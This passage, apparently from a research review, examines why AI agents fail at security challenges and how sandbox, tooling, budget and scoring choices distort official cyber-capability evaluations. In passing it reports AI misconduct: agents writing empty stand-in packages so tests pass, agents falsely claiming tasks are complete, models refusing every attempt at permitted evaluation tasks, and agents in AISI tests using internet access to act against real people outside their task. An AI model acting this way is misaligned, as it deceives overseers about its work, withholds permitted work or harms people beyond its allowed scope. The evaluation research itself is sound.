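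Deng and colleagues later built a new agent and measured its score as they added components one at a time, which tests tooling more fully than the documentation experiment did. The tool component gives the model clearly defined access to 38 security programs, combines them into ready-made procedures, and looks up documentation when the agent encounters something unfamiliar. All versions used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

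| Components | XBOW challenges | Single machines (of 13) | Computers in the network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools added 14 points on XBOW, well above the variation of 2 to 3 points between repeated trials. That is about 30% of the failures of the version with only a command line, twice the share that documentation fixed in PentestGPT. It is still less than half of 68%. At that rate, tools alone should have brought the score to about 85% (54 + 0.68 × 46). The complete agent did reach 85%, but 17 of the 31 additional points came from planning and memory. (The 77% in the table matches the earlier prediction only by coincidence, since it belongs to a different model and includes the planning component.)

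The estimate for tools depends on the order in which the researchers added the components. It measures how much tools help an agent with no planning or memory component, and they might help the complete agent more or less. The 68% also describes failures of older models, and GPT-5.2 may make fewer of the mistakes that tools prevent. Even so, the results suggest that a label such as "fixable with tools" overstates what tools will fix by a factor of two or more on these challenges. On the five-computer network, tools made no difference, though results there were measured on a coarse scale.

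### Longer runs with newer models

The models in the InterCode-CTF ablation date from 2024 and often gained little from long runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed around November 2025. AISI and the company Irregular each tested older and newer models on their own private security tasks, with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

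When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, agents solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and newer models gained more than older ones. These agents also had software that summarised earlier parts of a run so the model could keep going. The experiment therefore combines more time with better memory, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the models.

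McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTF challenges. They report that all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. However, their threshold for improvement is low. A model qualifies if its success rate rises by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling:

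$$g = \frac{y(50\text{M}) - y(25\text{M})}{\log_{10} 2} \geq 1$$

Here $y$ is the percentage of attempts that have succeeded by a given number of tokens. Each model makes 355 attempts (five at each of 71 challenges), so one extra success adds 0.28 points to $y$, and two extra successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to count as improvement. Some of the ten models probably gained much more than that, but the finding that all ten were improving does not imply that each improved by a large amount.

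The same analysis shows that newer models solved more of the challenges, solved them more reliably, and needed fewer tokens for those they solved. The best models now need little extra time on AISI's tasks. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of these tasks with only 2.5 million tokens.

Higher scores on longer runs don't show how the agents used the extra time. An agent might install a missing package, repair a script, wait for a slow calculation, or replace a wrong idea with the right one. Only the last is clearly unrelated to the practical explanation, and none of these studies counts how often each occurred.

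*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) partly separates persistence from tools, because all its agents had the same two tools for Cybench, a command line and Python. It measured how many of 39 challenges each model solved within a given spending limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, solved 76% for at most $0.80 each and 86% for at most $2.10 each. GPT-5.5 solved 94%, and most of its successes cost less than $0.80.

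DeepSeek v4 Flash used its tools about 145 times per challenge, while GPT-5.5 used them about 21 times. A tight limit would therefore have made DeepSeek look considerably worse and GPT-5.5 only slightly worse, even with the same machine and tools.

Kassianik and colleagues also found failures caused by refusals rather than by a lack of knowledge, tools or time. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tool and scored 0%, while the high-end GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9%. Anyone comparing scores across recent models has to exclude refusals before drawing conclusions about the environment.

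### When the limit isn't the cause

An agent that uses up its token budget may have failed for another reason. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that an anonymous "Model E" hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but a substantially larger budget brought almost no improvement. The model was evidently stuck, and the larger budget only made its failed runs longer.

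*AgentLSD* (2026), which tests agents on web challenges, found that 15 minutes per attempt was too short for some models. With 30 minutes, agents rarely ran out of time except on a few hard challenges, and they seldom reached the separate limit of 200 turns.

AISI describes a way to find the point at which giving an agent more time is no longer worth the cost. The method is to divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, for increasingly large budgets. The cost per success falls at first because more attempts succeed. It eventually rises because the additional money goes mostly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or taken a wrong path.

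### Settings that have nothing to do with tools

Some changes to the model's settings affect scores as much as removing packages does. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* tested three settings on 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, with one attempt per challenge. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, top-p excludes the least likely words, and the third setting caps reply length. The study did not vary the number of turns.

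Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 challenges with the default settings and 32 to 34 with top-p between 0.25 and 0.85. The researchers conclude that a strong model benefits from more freedom in choosing its words. But the model's best result for each of the three settings was 38, always at the default value, so all three results probably come from the same run. Chance alone could shift such a score by about three challenges in either direction, and if that run was lucky, all three settings would appear to have a best value when they don't.

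GPT-4.1 solved 20 challenges when replies were limited to 4,096 tokens, but only 10 when that limit was doubled. This larger effect is harder to attribute to luck. The researchers suspect that long replies distract the model from the task. The change did not involve the sandbox, yet it lowered the score far more than removing 26 packages did in the InterCode-CTF ablation, where the agent's score fell by less than 4%.

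Environment failures were among the rarest failures in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, and the agent's sandbox may be part of the reason. According to *D-CIPHER* (2025), which introduced the agent, the sandbox has internet access so that the agent can install new packages. The low count may mean that the agent rarely lacked anything it needed, or that it could usually install what it lacked.

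## Tests of installing software and repairing scripts

Installing a package and repairing a script are ordinary programming skills, so researchers can test them separately from security knowledge. If agents are bad at both, it is more plausible that these practical weaknesses explain their failures on security challenges, even where the logs of those attempts are ambiguous.

### Cryptography challenges with and without free installation

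For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology in January 2026, Iordache gave 15 of the AICrypto challenges to three models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, Grok 4.1, and a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons at greater length. Each model tried each challenge three times under three sets of rules, for a total of 405 runs:

- Reasoning only: the agent could read the challenge files but could not run code.
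- Standard library: the agent could also run Python, using only the functions that come with it.
- Open environment: the agent could also install any package or program from the internet.

Each attempt had a limit of 300 seconds and 25 steps. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with 45 attempts for each model under each set of rules.

| | Reasoning only | Standard library | Open environment |
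|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.7% | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 4.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 4.4% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| All three | 5.2% | 43.0% | 39.3% |

Running Python raised the average by 37.8 points, and Iordache argues from this that the models already know the attacks. But the thesis doesn't record whether the agents had identified the right attack. Besides doing arithmetic, an agent that can run code can test a guess, see it fail and think of another, so part of the gain may have come from recognizing attacks better. Nearly all agents in security research can already run Python, so this comparison does little to explain why they fail.

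When agents could install any package, their average success rate fell by 3.7 points, or 5 runs out of 135, which suggests that missing packages were not a major obstacle. Iordache attributes the drop to the work of choosing and installing tools. The logs contained failed installations, badly formed installation commands and conflicts between packages. On the nine challenges that agents solved in both environments, successful runs took an average of 82.7 seconds with free installation and 68.8 seconds with the standard library.

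The models differ by only a small number of runs. In the open environment, Haiku succeeded in 7 fewer runs (15.6 percentage points), Grok 4.1 in the same number, and its reasoning version in 2 more (4.4 points). Even Haiku's drop could be due to chance. If all runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten, and repeated attempts at the same challenge are not independent. Iordache suggests that extra tools hurt models below some threshold of reasoning ability and help those above it, which is plausible but based on a handful of runs.

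Iordache attributes time-outs in the open environment to failed installations, but time-outs fell slightly there, from 75 of the 135 runs to 68. Haiku's fell from 27 to 20. Two of its runs crashed, and another 12 failed without crashing or timing out. Iordache does not say how those 12 ended. Some may have reached the 25-step limit, since Haiku needed about a fifth more steps when it could install software.

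On one challenge, BabyRSA 2019, a single package made a large difference. Agents solved it in 1 of 9 attempts with the standard library and in 8 of 9 in the open environment, where they used a function from the package SymPy that finds the next prime number. Python's standard library has no such function, although a programmer can write one in a couple of dozen lines. On the other 14 challenges, allowing installation lowered the success rate from 45% (57 of 126 runs) to 36% (45 of 126).

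The number of challenges solved at least once rose from 9 to 10, and agents solved the additional one in only one run. They never solved three other challenges under any rules, so they evidently failed those for reasons other than missing packages.

The experiment did not test agents with the useful packages already installed. The results therefore combine the benefit of having a package with the burden of installing it, and the two may largely cancel out. The selection of challenges also favours those where tools seemed likely to help, so the benefit of letting agents install software freely could be even smaller on other challenges. For tasks that require specialised tools, Iordache recommends installing the packages in advance and using a more capable model.

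### Version conflicts and missing system libraries

Benchmarks on general software show in more detail how installations go wrong. A version conflict arises when two packages need different versions of a third. A Python environment normally holds only one version of each package, so the agent has to find releases of the two packages that work with the same version of the third. Some projects therefore supply a lock file, which lists exact versions that work together.

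*SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent called Repo2Run failed on a smart-home project with such a list. The project's own installer stopped because of a version conflict. The agent tried similar commands, then bypassed the list and used pip, which installed different versions of some packages and caused new errors. A bad installation like this can also seem to work at first and cause an error only several steps later, when the agent has moved on.

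The other common obstacle is a missing system library or compiler, as with gmpy2. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent compiling the Bitcoin software, that is, turning its source code into a program that can run. The build failed because a networking library was missing, but the agent worked this out, installed the library and completed the build. An agent in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* used all 120 of its turns trying to build a Java analysis program, at one point with made-up version numbers, and never discovered that the machine lacked the tools to compile C++. Another agent wasted 17 of its 25 turns because it had started several installations at once and they blocked each other.

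In 73 of that study's 182 failed runs, the agent misused an analysis program after installation. Installation or build failures occurred in 67, and some runs had both problems. A third of the failed runs contained at least three consecutive compilation errors that the agent did not resolve.

Zhou and colleagues tested eight systems on 100 Python projects, giving each system an hour per project to make the project's tests and documented commands work. Their own system, SetupX, succeeded on 92% and Claude Code on 73%. Both ran on the model Qwen3.5-plus, so Claude Code's result is for Anthropic's agent software with another company's model. Of Claude Code's 27 failures, 10 involved incomplete or invalid installations, 6 involved version conflicts, 5 involved missing compilers or system libraries, and 7 involved incorrect checks of the result.

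SetupX can look up repairs that worked on other projects and can return the machine to an earlier state after a bad installation. Removing the stored repairs lowered its score from 92% to 82%, so they accounted for about half of its lead over Claude Code. Replacing Qwen3.5-plus with the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 left the score at 92%, and Zhou and colleagues infer that the design of the system matters more than the model. However, only eight failures remained to be fixed, so a better model had little room to improve the score.

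*Build-Bench* compared models that had to write all their commands in advance with agents that could read the error messages and try again. Both were tested on compiling C and C++ projects from GitHub. The researchers drew 385 projects at random and kept the 148 that people could compile and that met their other criteria. A build counted as a success only if it produced every program file on a list the researchers had made by hand.

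| Model | Commands written in advance | With error messages and retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini | 33.1% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 35.8% | 57.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 64.1% |

The models' scores were within 7 points of each other without error feedback but 26 points apart with it, so the models evidently differed much more in how well they recovered from a failed build than in how well they started one. Many early security agents used GPT-4o, the weakest model here, so they may have been unusually bad at getting past a failed installation.

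Some failures came from missing information. In 39 of the projects, the build instructions were outside the project's files, such as on a website. When the agent could follow links to find them, GPT-4o's score rose to 53.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 67.6%, the best result in the study.

Newer models seem to do much better at this kind of work. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software for deployment, reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 14 of 15 valid attempts in July 2026. The trial used selected tasks, and the researchers later corrected the automatic checks for two of them, so the result doesn't estimate the model's score on the full benchmark.

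### Stopping too early

An agent may also fail because it gives up too early. *EnvAgent* (2026) compares agents that set up scientific software and finds that the standard ones often quit after a failed attempt. One of these, using Claude Opus 4, built 25 of 54 environments and spent an average of 84 seconds on each. EnvAgent, which keeps trying for much longer, built 49 with the same model, but it averaged about 43 minutes on each and cost 18 times as much. The two agents also differ in other ways, so persistence may not explain the whole gap.

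Other agents stop because they wrongly judge the task complete. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a benchmark, DeployBench, in which this happened in 102 of 181 failures. The agents had run checks that did not cover the whole task. In the software-analysis study, a simple agent running on GPT-5-nano claimed success on every task, and the researchers could confirm 9%. With Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, the same agent claimed success on 87% and the researchers confirmed 63%, so its claims were more often right.

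Matter also tested what agents do when they can't obtain a package, a situation similar to a CTF sandbox without internet access. Its small test projects needed a package from, for example, a private server for which the agent had no password. The agents usually wrote a substitute, often an empty imitation that let the project's tests pass without doing the real work. With SetupX and Qwen3.5-plus, this happened in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs in which the prompt forbade it. With a simpler agent that had both a direct rule and a clear way to report the problem, it happened in none of 16 runs.

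The agents in Matter's tests tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a replacement. This is bad for someone who wants working software, but it shows that these agents don't simply get stuck when an installation fails. The small Qwen3-8B model in Havard's tests, by contrast, kept trying to install a library it could have done without. On a security challenge, writing a replacement would be sensible if it did the calculation the challenge needs.

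### Why small models repeat a failed call

Agents often repeat a command that has just failed, and researchers usually attribute this to the model not understanding the error. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested that explanation on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The largest is about a fifth the size of Qwen3-8B.

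The experiment compares two moments in the same task. Before the failure, the model sees only the task and the earlier successful steps. After it, the model also sees a call that failed and the resulting error message. Gumaan chose the failed calls in advance, for example by removing a required argument from a correct call, so every model faced the same mistakes. The measure, called corrective gain, is the change in how likely the model is to write the failed call:

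$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, \text{failed call and error})$$

Here $a$ is the failed call, $C$ is the model's context before the failure, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the call. A positive $G$ means that showing the error made the model less likely to repeat the call, as intended.

$G$ was negative for all six models. On average, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely after the failure. When Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. If the models always chose the most likely next token, they would produce the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate after the failure varied widely by model family, from 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models to 3% or less for the other three.

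To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. About 83% of the effect remained. The models were mainly copying text in their context, and the content of the error message made little difference. Neither a longer message with a hint about the right argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably reduced the effect.

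Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks by itself. Of its failed calls, 31% exactly repeated an earlier failed call. Deleting failed calls from the record raised the share of repeats to 80%, because the model's input was then identical to its input before the mistake, and it made the same mistake again. Software that blocked repeats lowered their share to 8%, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks, the same as before. In one run, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it.

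Repetition was therefore mostly a symptom in this experiment. The model repeated itself when it could not generate a better action, and preventing the repeats did not change that. The same may be true of the two thirds of failed runs in which Yu and colleagues found repeated mistakes. But their agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and Gumaan's results may not apply to models of that size. Within each family, the effect was milder in the larger model. A line fitted through all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate because leaving out a single model can move it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

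### Repairing code from error messages

Larger models learn from error messages, and *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) measured how much. Seven models wrote short Python functions for 164 problems from HumanEval, an older and fairly easy benchmark. If a function failed its tests, the model saw the error and had up to four chances to fix it.

| Model | Failed at first | Repaired | Share repaired |
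|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 | 11 | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 23 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 28 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 16 | 73% |

More capable models generally repair a larger share of their failures, though not in strict order. The table probably understates the advantage of strong models, because the problems they fail on the first attempt tend to be harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, because some of its first failures were not programming mistakes. Its reasoning text sometimes prevented the test software from extracting its code.

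Models made most repairs in the first two rounds, and their success depended on the type of error. They fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of the cases in which the code ran and gave a wrong answer. A model can see from an undefined-name error what to look for, but a failed test gives it little indication of why the answer is wrong.

Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, solved 77% of the problems by reading its errors and repairing its code, and 80% with five fresh attempts. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93% by repair and 91% with fresh attempts. This is weak evidence that stronger models make better use of errors, because each difference is only four or five problems and the fresh attempts also used more random word choice.

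Repair was much less effective on harder problems. On 50 tasks from programming competitions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at first and 8 (16%) after repairs, though it had fixed nearly three quarters of its mistakes on easy functions. Llama 3.1 8B gained only one. Debugging skill is therefore hard to separate from understanding the problem, even in a test with no security content.

*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) found a similar divide with Dafny, a programming language whose checker must be able to prove that the code is correct. Most models made no progress when they had only the compiler's error messages. Gemma 4-31B was the exception, reaching 90.91% within five attempts. Larger models generally used the messages well when they were also given the outline of the function.

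Recognising an error is also easier than fixing it. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) inserted 9,471 errors, such as wrong version numbers and missing dependencies, into installation instructions. Agents had to classify each error, describe it, propose a fix, and write a script that set up the project. They could often locate the error but had difficulty correcting it. *EvoConfig* (2026) reports that OpenHands, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3, scored 58.7 for identifying the type of error, 51.9 for describing it, and 33.8 for suggesting a fix. Some gap would appear for any agent, because choosing from a short list of error types is easier than writing a fix.

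How an agent receives error messages also matters. The software-analysis study tested its best agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without a filter that picks out likely error lines from long logs. Without the filter, confirmed successes fell from 89% to 51%. This was a single run of 35 tasks, but a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Security agents that see only the first few hundred characters of an output have the opposite problem, because the error may be cut off.

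### What carries over to security challenges

Errors such as a missing compiler are the same whether the agent is setting up a research project or a cryptography script, and a model that recovers from them in one setting will probably recover in the other. Results from *Build-Bench* and Arimbur both suggest that generally more capable models are better at recovering from such errors, so failed installations and simple script errors should explain fewer failures for current models than for those from 2023 and 2024.

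The failure rates in software benchmarks don't carry over to CTFs. A large software project may need dozens of packages in compatible versions, while a CTF script often needs only one or two on a disposable machine, so version conflicts should be rarer in CTFs than in SetupX's benchmark. But software benchmarks usually provide internet access and generous limits. The software-analysis agents had five hours and 120 turns for each task. An agent with 10 or 15 turns and no connection could fail at an installation it would find easy under those conditions.

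In a CTF, the agent can also take any route to the flag. If SymPy is unavailable, it can write the function it needs instead of installing the package. In a setup benchmark, the same workaround counts as a failure or even as cheating. Stopping too early is also less of a problem in a CTF, at least when the agent can submit a flag, learn that it is wrong and continue.

Debugging is probably harder in security challenges than these tests suggest. In Arimbur's experiment, the model was given a description of what each function should do, and a test showed when the result was wrong. Models repaired less than half of their wrong answers on HumanEval, even though the goal was clear and they could choose any method. In a cryptography challenge, a script may run without errors but print meaningless characters. The agent then has to work out whether it made a small programming mistake, misunderstood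 the attack, or chose the wrong attack. If it can't tell, it may abandon a correct attack or keep debugging a script that could never have worked.

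## How environment failures affect official measurements of cyber capability

Governments and AI companies use security challenges to judge how dangerous a model is, often before its release. For example, a model meets one criterion for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber capability threshold if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). If an agent fails in testing because its sandbox lacks a package, evaluators may rate the model as less dangerous than it is.

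Evaluators try to prevent under-measurement through elicitation, which means working on prompts, tools and budgets to draw out what a model can do. With too little elicitation, a model scores lower than it would with a better set-up.

### Early scores that rose with a better set-up

In early 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks (30%). By the end of that year, Turtayev and colleagues' agent had solved 81 of 85. Not all of the difference can be attributed to elicitation, because the second agent used newer models from another company and faced a slightly different set of tasks.

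Keeping the model fixed gives a fairer comparison. GPT-4o solved 43 tasks in the original set-up and 79 in Turtayev and colleagues' improved one, so better elicitation nearly doubled its score. Added packages probably account for only a few of the 36 extra tasks, since the best agent solved only three fewer tasks without them. Gemini 1.0 might have gained less, because a weaker model may not make good use of extra turns and tools.

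Google's security researchers reported an even larger jump in *Project Naptime* (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). Meta had tested whether models could find inputs that make small programs mishandle their memory. The models saw only the source code, and the best score in one category was 5%. *Project Naptime* let models reason at length, run Python, use a debugger and try several times, and the best score in that category rose to 100%. The low score was largely due to missing tools. But both figures are the best among the models tested, so newer models may have contributed to the gain. Extra attempts would also have raised the score even without the tools.

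### Scoring a task that the environment blocked

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 tasks. The model solves 40, and a broken environment blocks another 12. The score then depends on how the evaluators treat those 12 tasks:

| Treatment of the 12 blocked tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Exclude them | 40 / 88 | 45% |
| Assume the model would have solved them all | 52 / 100 | 52% |

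If the model would have solved a share $q$ of the blocked tasks on a working machine, its true score is

$$S = \frac{40 + 12q}{100}$$

Counting the blocked tasks as failures sets $q$ to 0, and the most generous treatment sets it to 1. Excluding them is equivalent to setting $q$ to 40/88, the model's success rate on the other tasks, which assumes that the blocked tasks are about as hard as the rest. Tasks that need unusual software may well be harder, in which case 45% is too high.

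If a company required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50%, this model would need them only under the third treatment. The evaluators could measure the score directly by repairing the 12 tasks and running them again. It would probably be well below 52%, because better tools fixed less than half of the failures that Deng and colleagues had labelled as fixable with tools in their experiments.

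The count of 12 blocked tasks also depends on judgment. Yu and colleagues' annotators disagreed on one run in five about whether the agent had made a wrong assumption about its environment. If another evaluator decided that the environment had blocked 18 tasks, the score would be 49% with those tasks excluded and 58% if the agent had solved all of them.

Published scores involve the same choice. Anthropic's 100% score for Claude Mythos Preview on Cybench leaves out the five tasks the model did not attempt. Counting them as failures would lower the score to 87.5%. Either figure is defensible if the evaluators state the number of tasks, but a reader who sees only "100%" may assume the model solved all 40.

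Repeated attempts can make up for a temporary fault, such as a lost connection, but not for a missing package. If an agent always solves a task unless a temporary fault stops the run, and this happens 10% of the time, its average success rate is 90%. But it solves the task at least once in three attempts 99.9% of the time ($1 - 0.1^3$).

The effect of a temporary environment fault on a score depends on how the evaluator combines runs. AISI averages several runs per task, and in April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at its expert-level CTF tasks. A temporary fault would lower that average. The benchmark ExploitBench combines the best results from three runs, so a single interrupted run often makes no difference.

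### Whether installing and debugging should count

One view is that set-up failures hide a model's capability, so evaluators should remove them. A competent attacker prepares a machine once and reuses it for every later run. If a package takes a minute to install, its absence from a test sandbox has little bearing on how dangerous the model is. AISI followed similar reasoning in its tests, where it allowed internet access and had the model companies' cyber filters turned off to assess the models' maximum capability.

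But a novice attacker who relies on the model for everything won't know which packages to install, so the agent's ability to set up its own machine affects how much harm that person could do. Evaluators who keep removing obstacles may also end up measuring their own skill along with the model's. After adding a missing package, they could add its documentation, and then a hint about when to use it.

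The opposing view is that installing and debugging software are part of cyber capability and should count when it is measured. An attacker's software often fails under unfamiliar conditions, and an agent that can't repair it will need human help. A sandbox where nothing goes wrong would also hide real differences between models. On *Build-Bench*, the models differed far more when they could respond to errors than when they wrote all their commands in advance.

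However, an obstacle tests an agent only if the agent could overcome it. If the sandbox has no internet connection and the task requires a program too large for the agent to write, the best and worst agents will both fail, and their scores will reflect the sandbox rather than their ability. Evaluators would identify most such cases by having a person attempt the task on the agent's machine, with the same tools and limits. If the person succeeds, the agent's failure should count; otherwise, the evaluators should repair or exclude the task.

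This test doesn't resolve every case. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a human expert solved ten challenges modelled on real security incidents before the evaluators gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with standard security tools. One challenge required finding a folder that the website's owner had left open to the public. Instead of using the standard search tools, the agents wrote their own scripts with their own lists of likely folder names, and they failed when the list lacked the right name.

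Nothing was missing from the machine in those runs, so a strict evaluator would count the failures against the agents. But Wiz Research and Irregular conclude that models need specific prompting to use specialised software. If a sentence in the prompt would have fixed the problem, an attacker could have added it, and the original score would understate the danger. A sensible compromise is to report two scores, one with minimal help for the agent and one with every preparation an attacker could reasonably make.

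### The agent's machine and the target

Evaluators can resolve much of the dispute by distinguishing the agent's own machine from the target. Attackers can install packages on their own machines, buy a faster computer or wait longer for a calculation, so evaluators testing maximum capability should provide the same software, computing power and time. But because attackers can't prepare the target, an agent that breaks into a server without Python should have to deal with that, as a real intruder would.

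An attacker can do less debugging than installing in advance, because nobody can repair a script before the agent has written it. Poor debugging should therefore usually count against the agent on either machine. Evaluators still have to make sure that the agent sees the full error message, since an attacker could easily remove a limit on output length.

In many CTF benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether a missing program is an oversight or part of the puzzle. In InterCode-CTF, for example, the agent works on the same machine that holds the challenge files, so the absence of a program that tries known attacks on RSA keys could be either.

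### A benchmark that fixes the tools and varies the scaffold

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It gives the agent a thoroughly prepared machine, with V8's source code, working copies of V8, and standard tools for building and debugging software. The agent also receives the developers' fix for the flaw. The target has the same defences as the version the public uses. Lee and Brumley criticise tests that switch such defences off, because doing so changes which capability the tests measure.

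They also fix the version of all software on the machine, from the operating system to the packages that V8 needs. Otherwise, rebuilding the sandbox a year later could install newer packages that break a task or change how a flaw behaves, and scores could change even though the models had not. The environments of two older benchmarks were hard to rebuild for this reason.

Each run can last up to 300 turns, with no limit on time or cost. Lee and Brumley reject a time limit because some companies' servers respond more slowly than others. They cite another benchmark, ExploitGym, in which some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. In such a test, a slow server would make a model look weak. The 300-turn limit seems to have caused few failures, since unsuccessful runs stopped making progress at widely varying points instead of clustering near turn 300.

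To separate the model from its scaffold, they test it under up to three conditions. The first uses the same simple software for every model. The second adds automatic reminders, for example when the agent tries to stop early or has used three quarters of its turns. The third, which they applied only to GPT-5.5, replaces the simple software with the model company's own agent program. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws GPT-5.5 exploited to each degree:

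| | Simple software | With reminders | OpenAI's agent program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw | 27 | 32 | 31 |
| Gained some control within V8's internal barrier | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| Ran code of its choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average cost per run | $51 | $67 | $10 |

Reminders in the scaffold raised the count from 13 to 22 in the middle of the range, but they made almost no difference at the top and did not bring GPT-5.5 close to Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 flaws with the simple software and on 16 with reminders. These results also show that the sandbox contained what an agent needs for at least those 18 flaws.

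Reminders seem to have hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached partial control on 16 flaws without them and 8 with them. But Lee and Brumley also report that about three times as many calls to the model's servers failed in the runs with reminders, ending some runs early. Results on the easiest step suggest that these failures mattered a lot. In that step, an agent only has to make V8 execute the corrected code, which is mostly a matter of reading the correction. Gemini managed this for 40 flaws without reminders and 29 with them. A reminder is unlikely to make a capable model lose such a basic skill, so broken runs probably explain part of the drop. Other evaluators could also include a few very easy steps, since unexpected failures there would indicate a fault in the test.

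### Testing with restricted internet access

AISI used to give agents internet access in its cyber tests to mirror the tools an attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its highest-risk tests after agents used that access to take action against real people outside their task. By October 2026 it had tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It then resumed most of its evaluations.

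Tighter controls could bring back the problem of missing packages, because even an agent that understands the error message can't download what it needs. Evaluators can install likely packages in advance, which means guessing what every agent will want, or keep a copy of the public package collection on a server inside the closed network. The copy is better if they also want to observe how the agent handles installation, because the agent can still choose packages, run into version conflicts and fix them.

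Some tasks require access to public websites as well as software packages. One challenge by Wiz Research and Irregular required agents to search public code repositories for exposed credentials, and none of the agents tried this. In a closed network, even an agent that tried would fail unless the evaluators had built an imitation of the public site.

A change in internet access also makes older scores harder to compare with newer ones. If a new model scores lower than its predecessor on the same tasks, it may be less capable, or it may have lacked downloads that the older model could use. Evaluators can check which is true by rerunning the older model under the new restrictions.

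### Results from late 2026

AISI's first published test of OpenAI's Astra models after these changes used Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, so the results measure capability and don't show what the public versions will agree to do.

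The phrase "every completed run" leaves out one run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended its twelfth, according to Thesis9. AISI excluded that run, which gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 100%. Counting it as a failure would give 92%. The choice matters little here, because the small number of runs creates more uncertainty than the exclusion does. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

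Excluding interrupted runs can distort results in longer tests. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports median times to success of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At a hypothetical rate of one random infrastructure fault per 500 hours, faults would interrupt about 3% of 15.4-hour runs and 8% of 42.6-hour runs. Excluding interrupted runs would therefore remove a larger share of slow runs than fast ones. If difficult attacks take longer, the remaining runs would make the model look faster and more reliable than it is.

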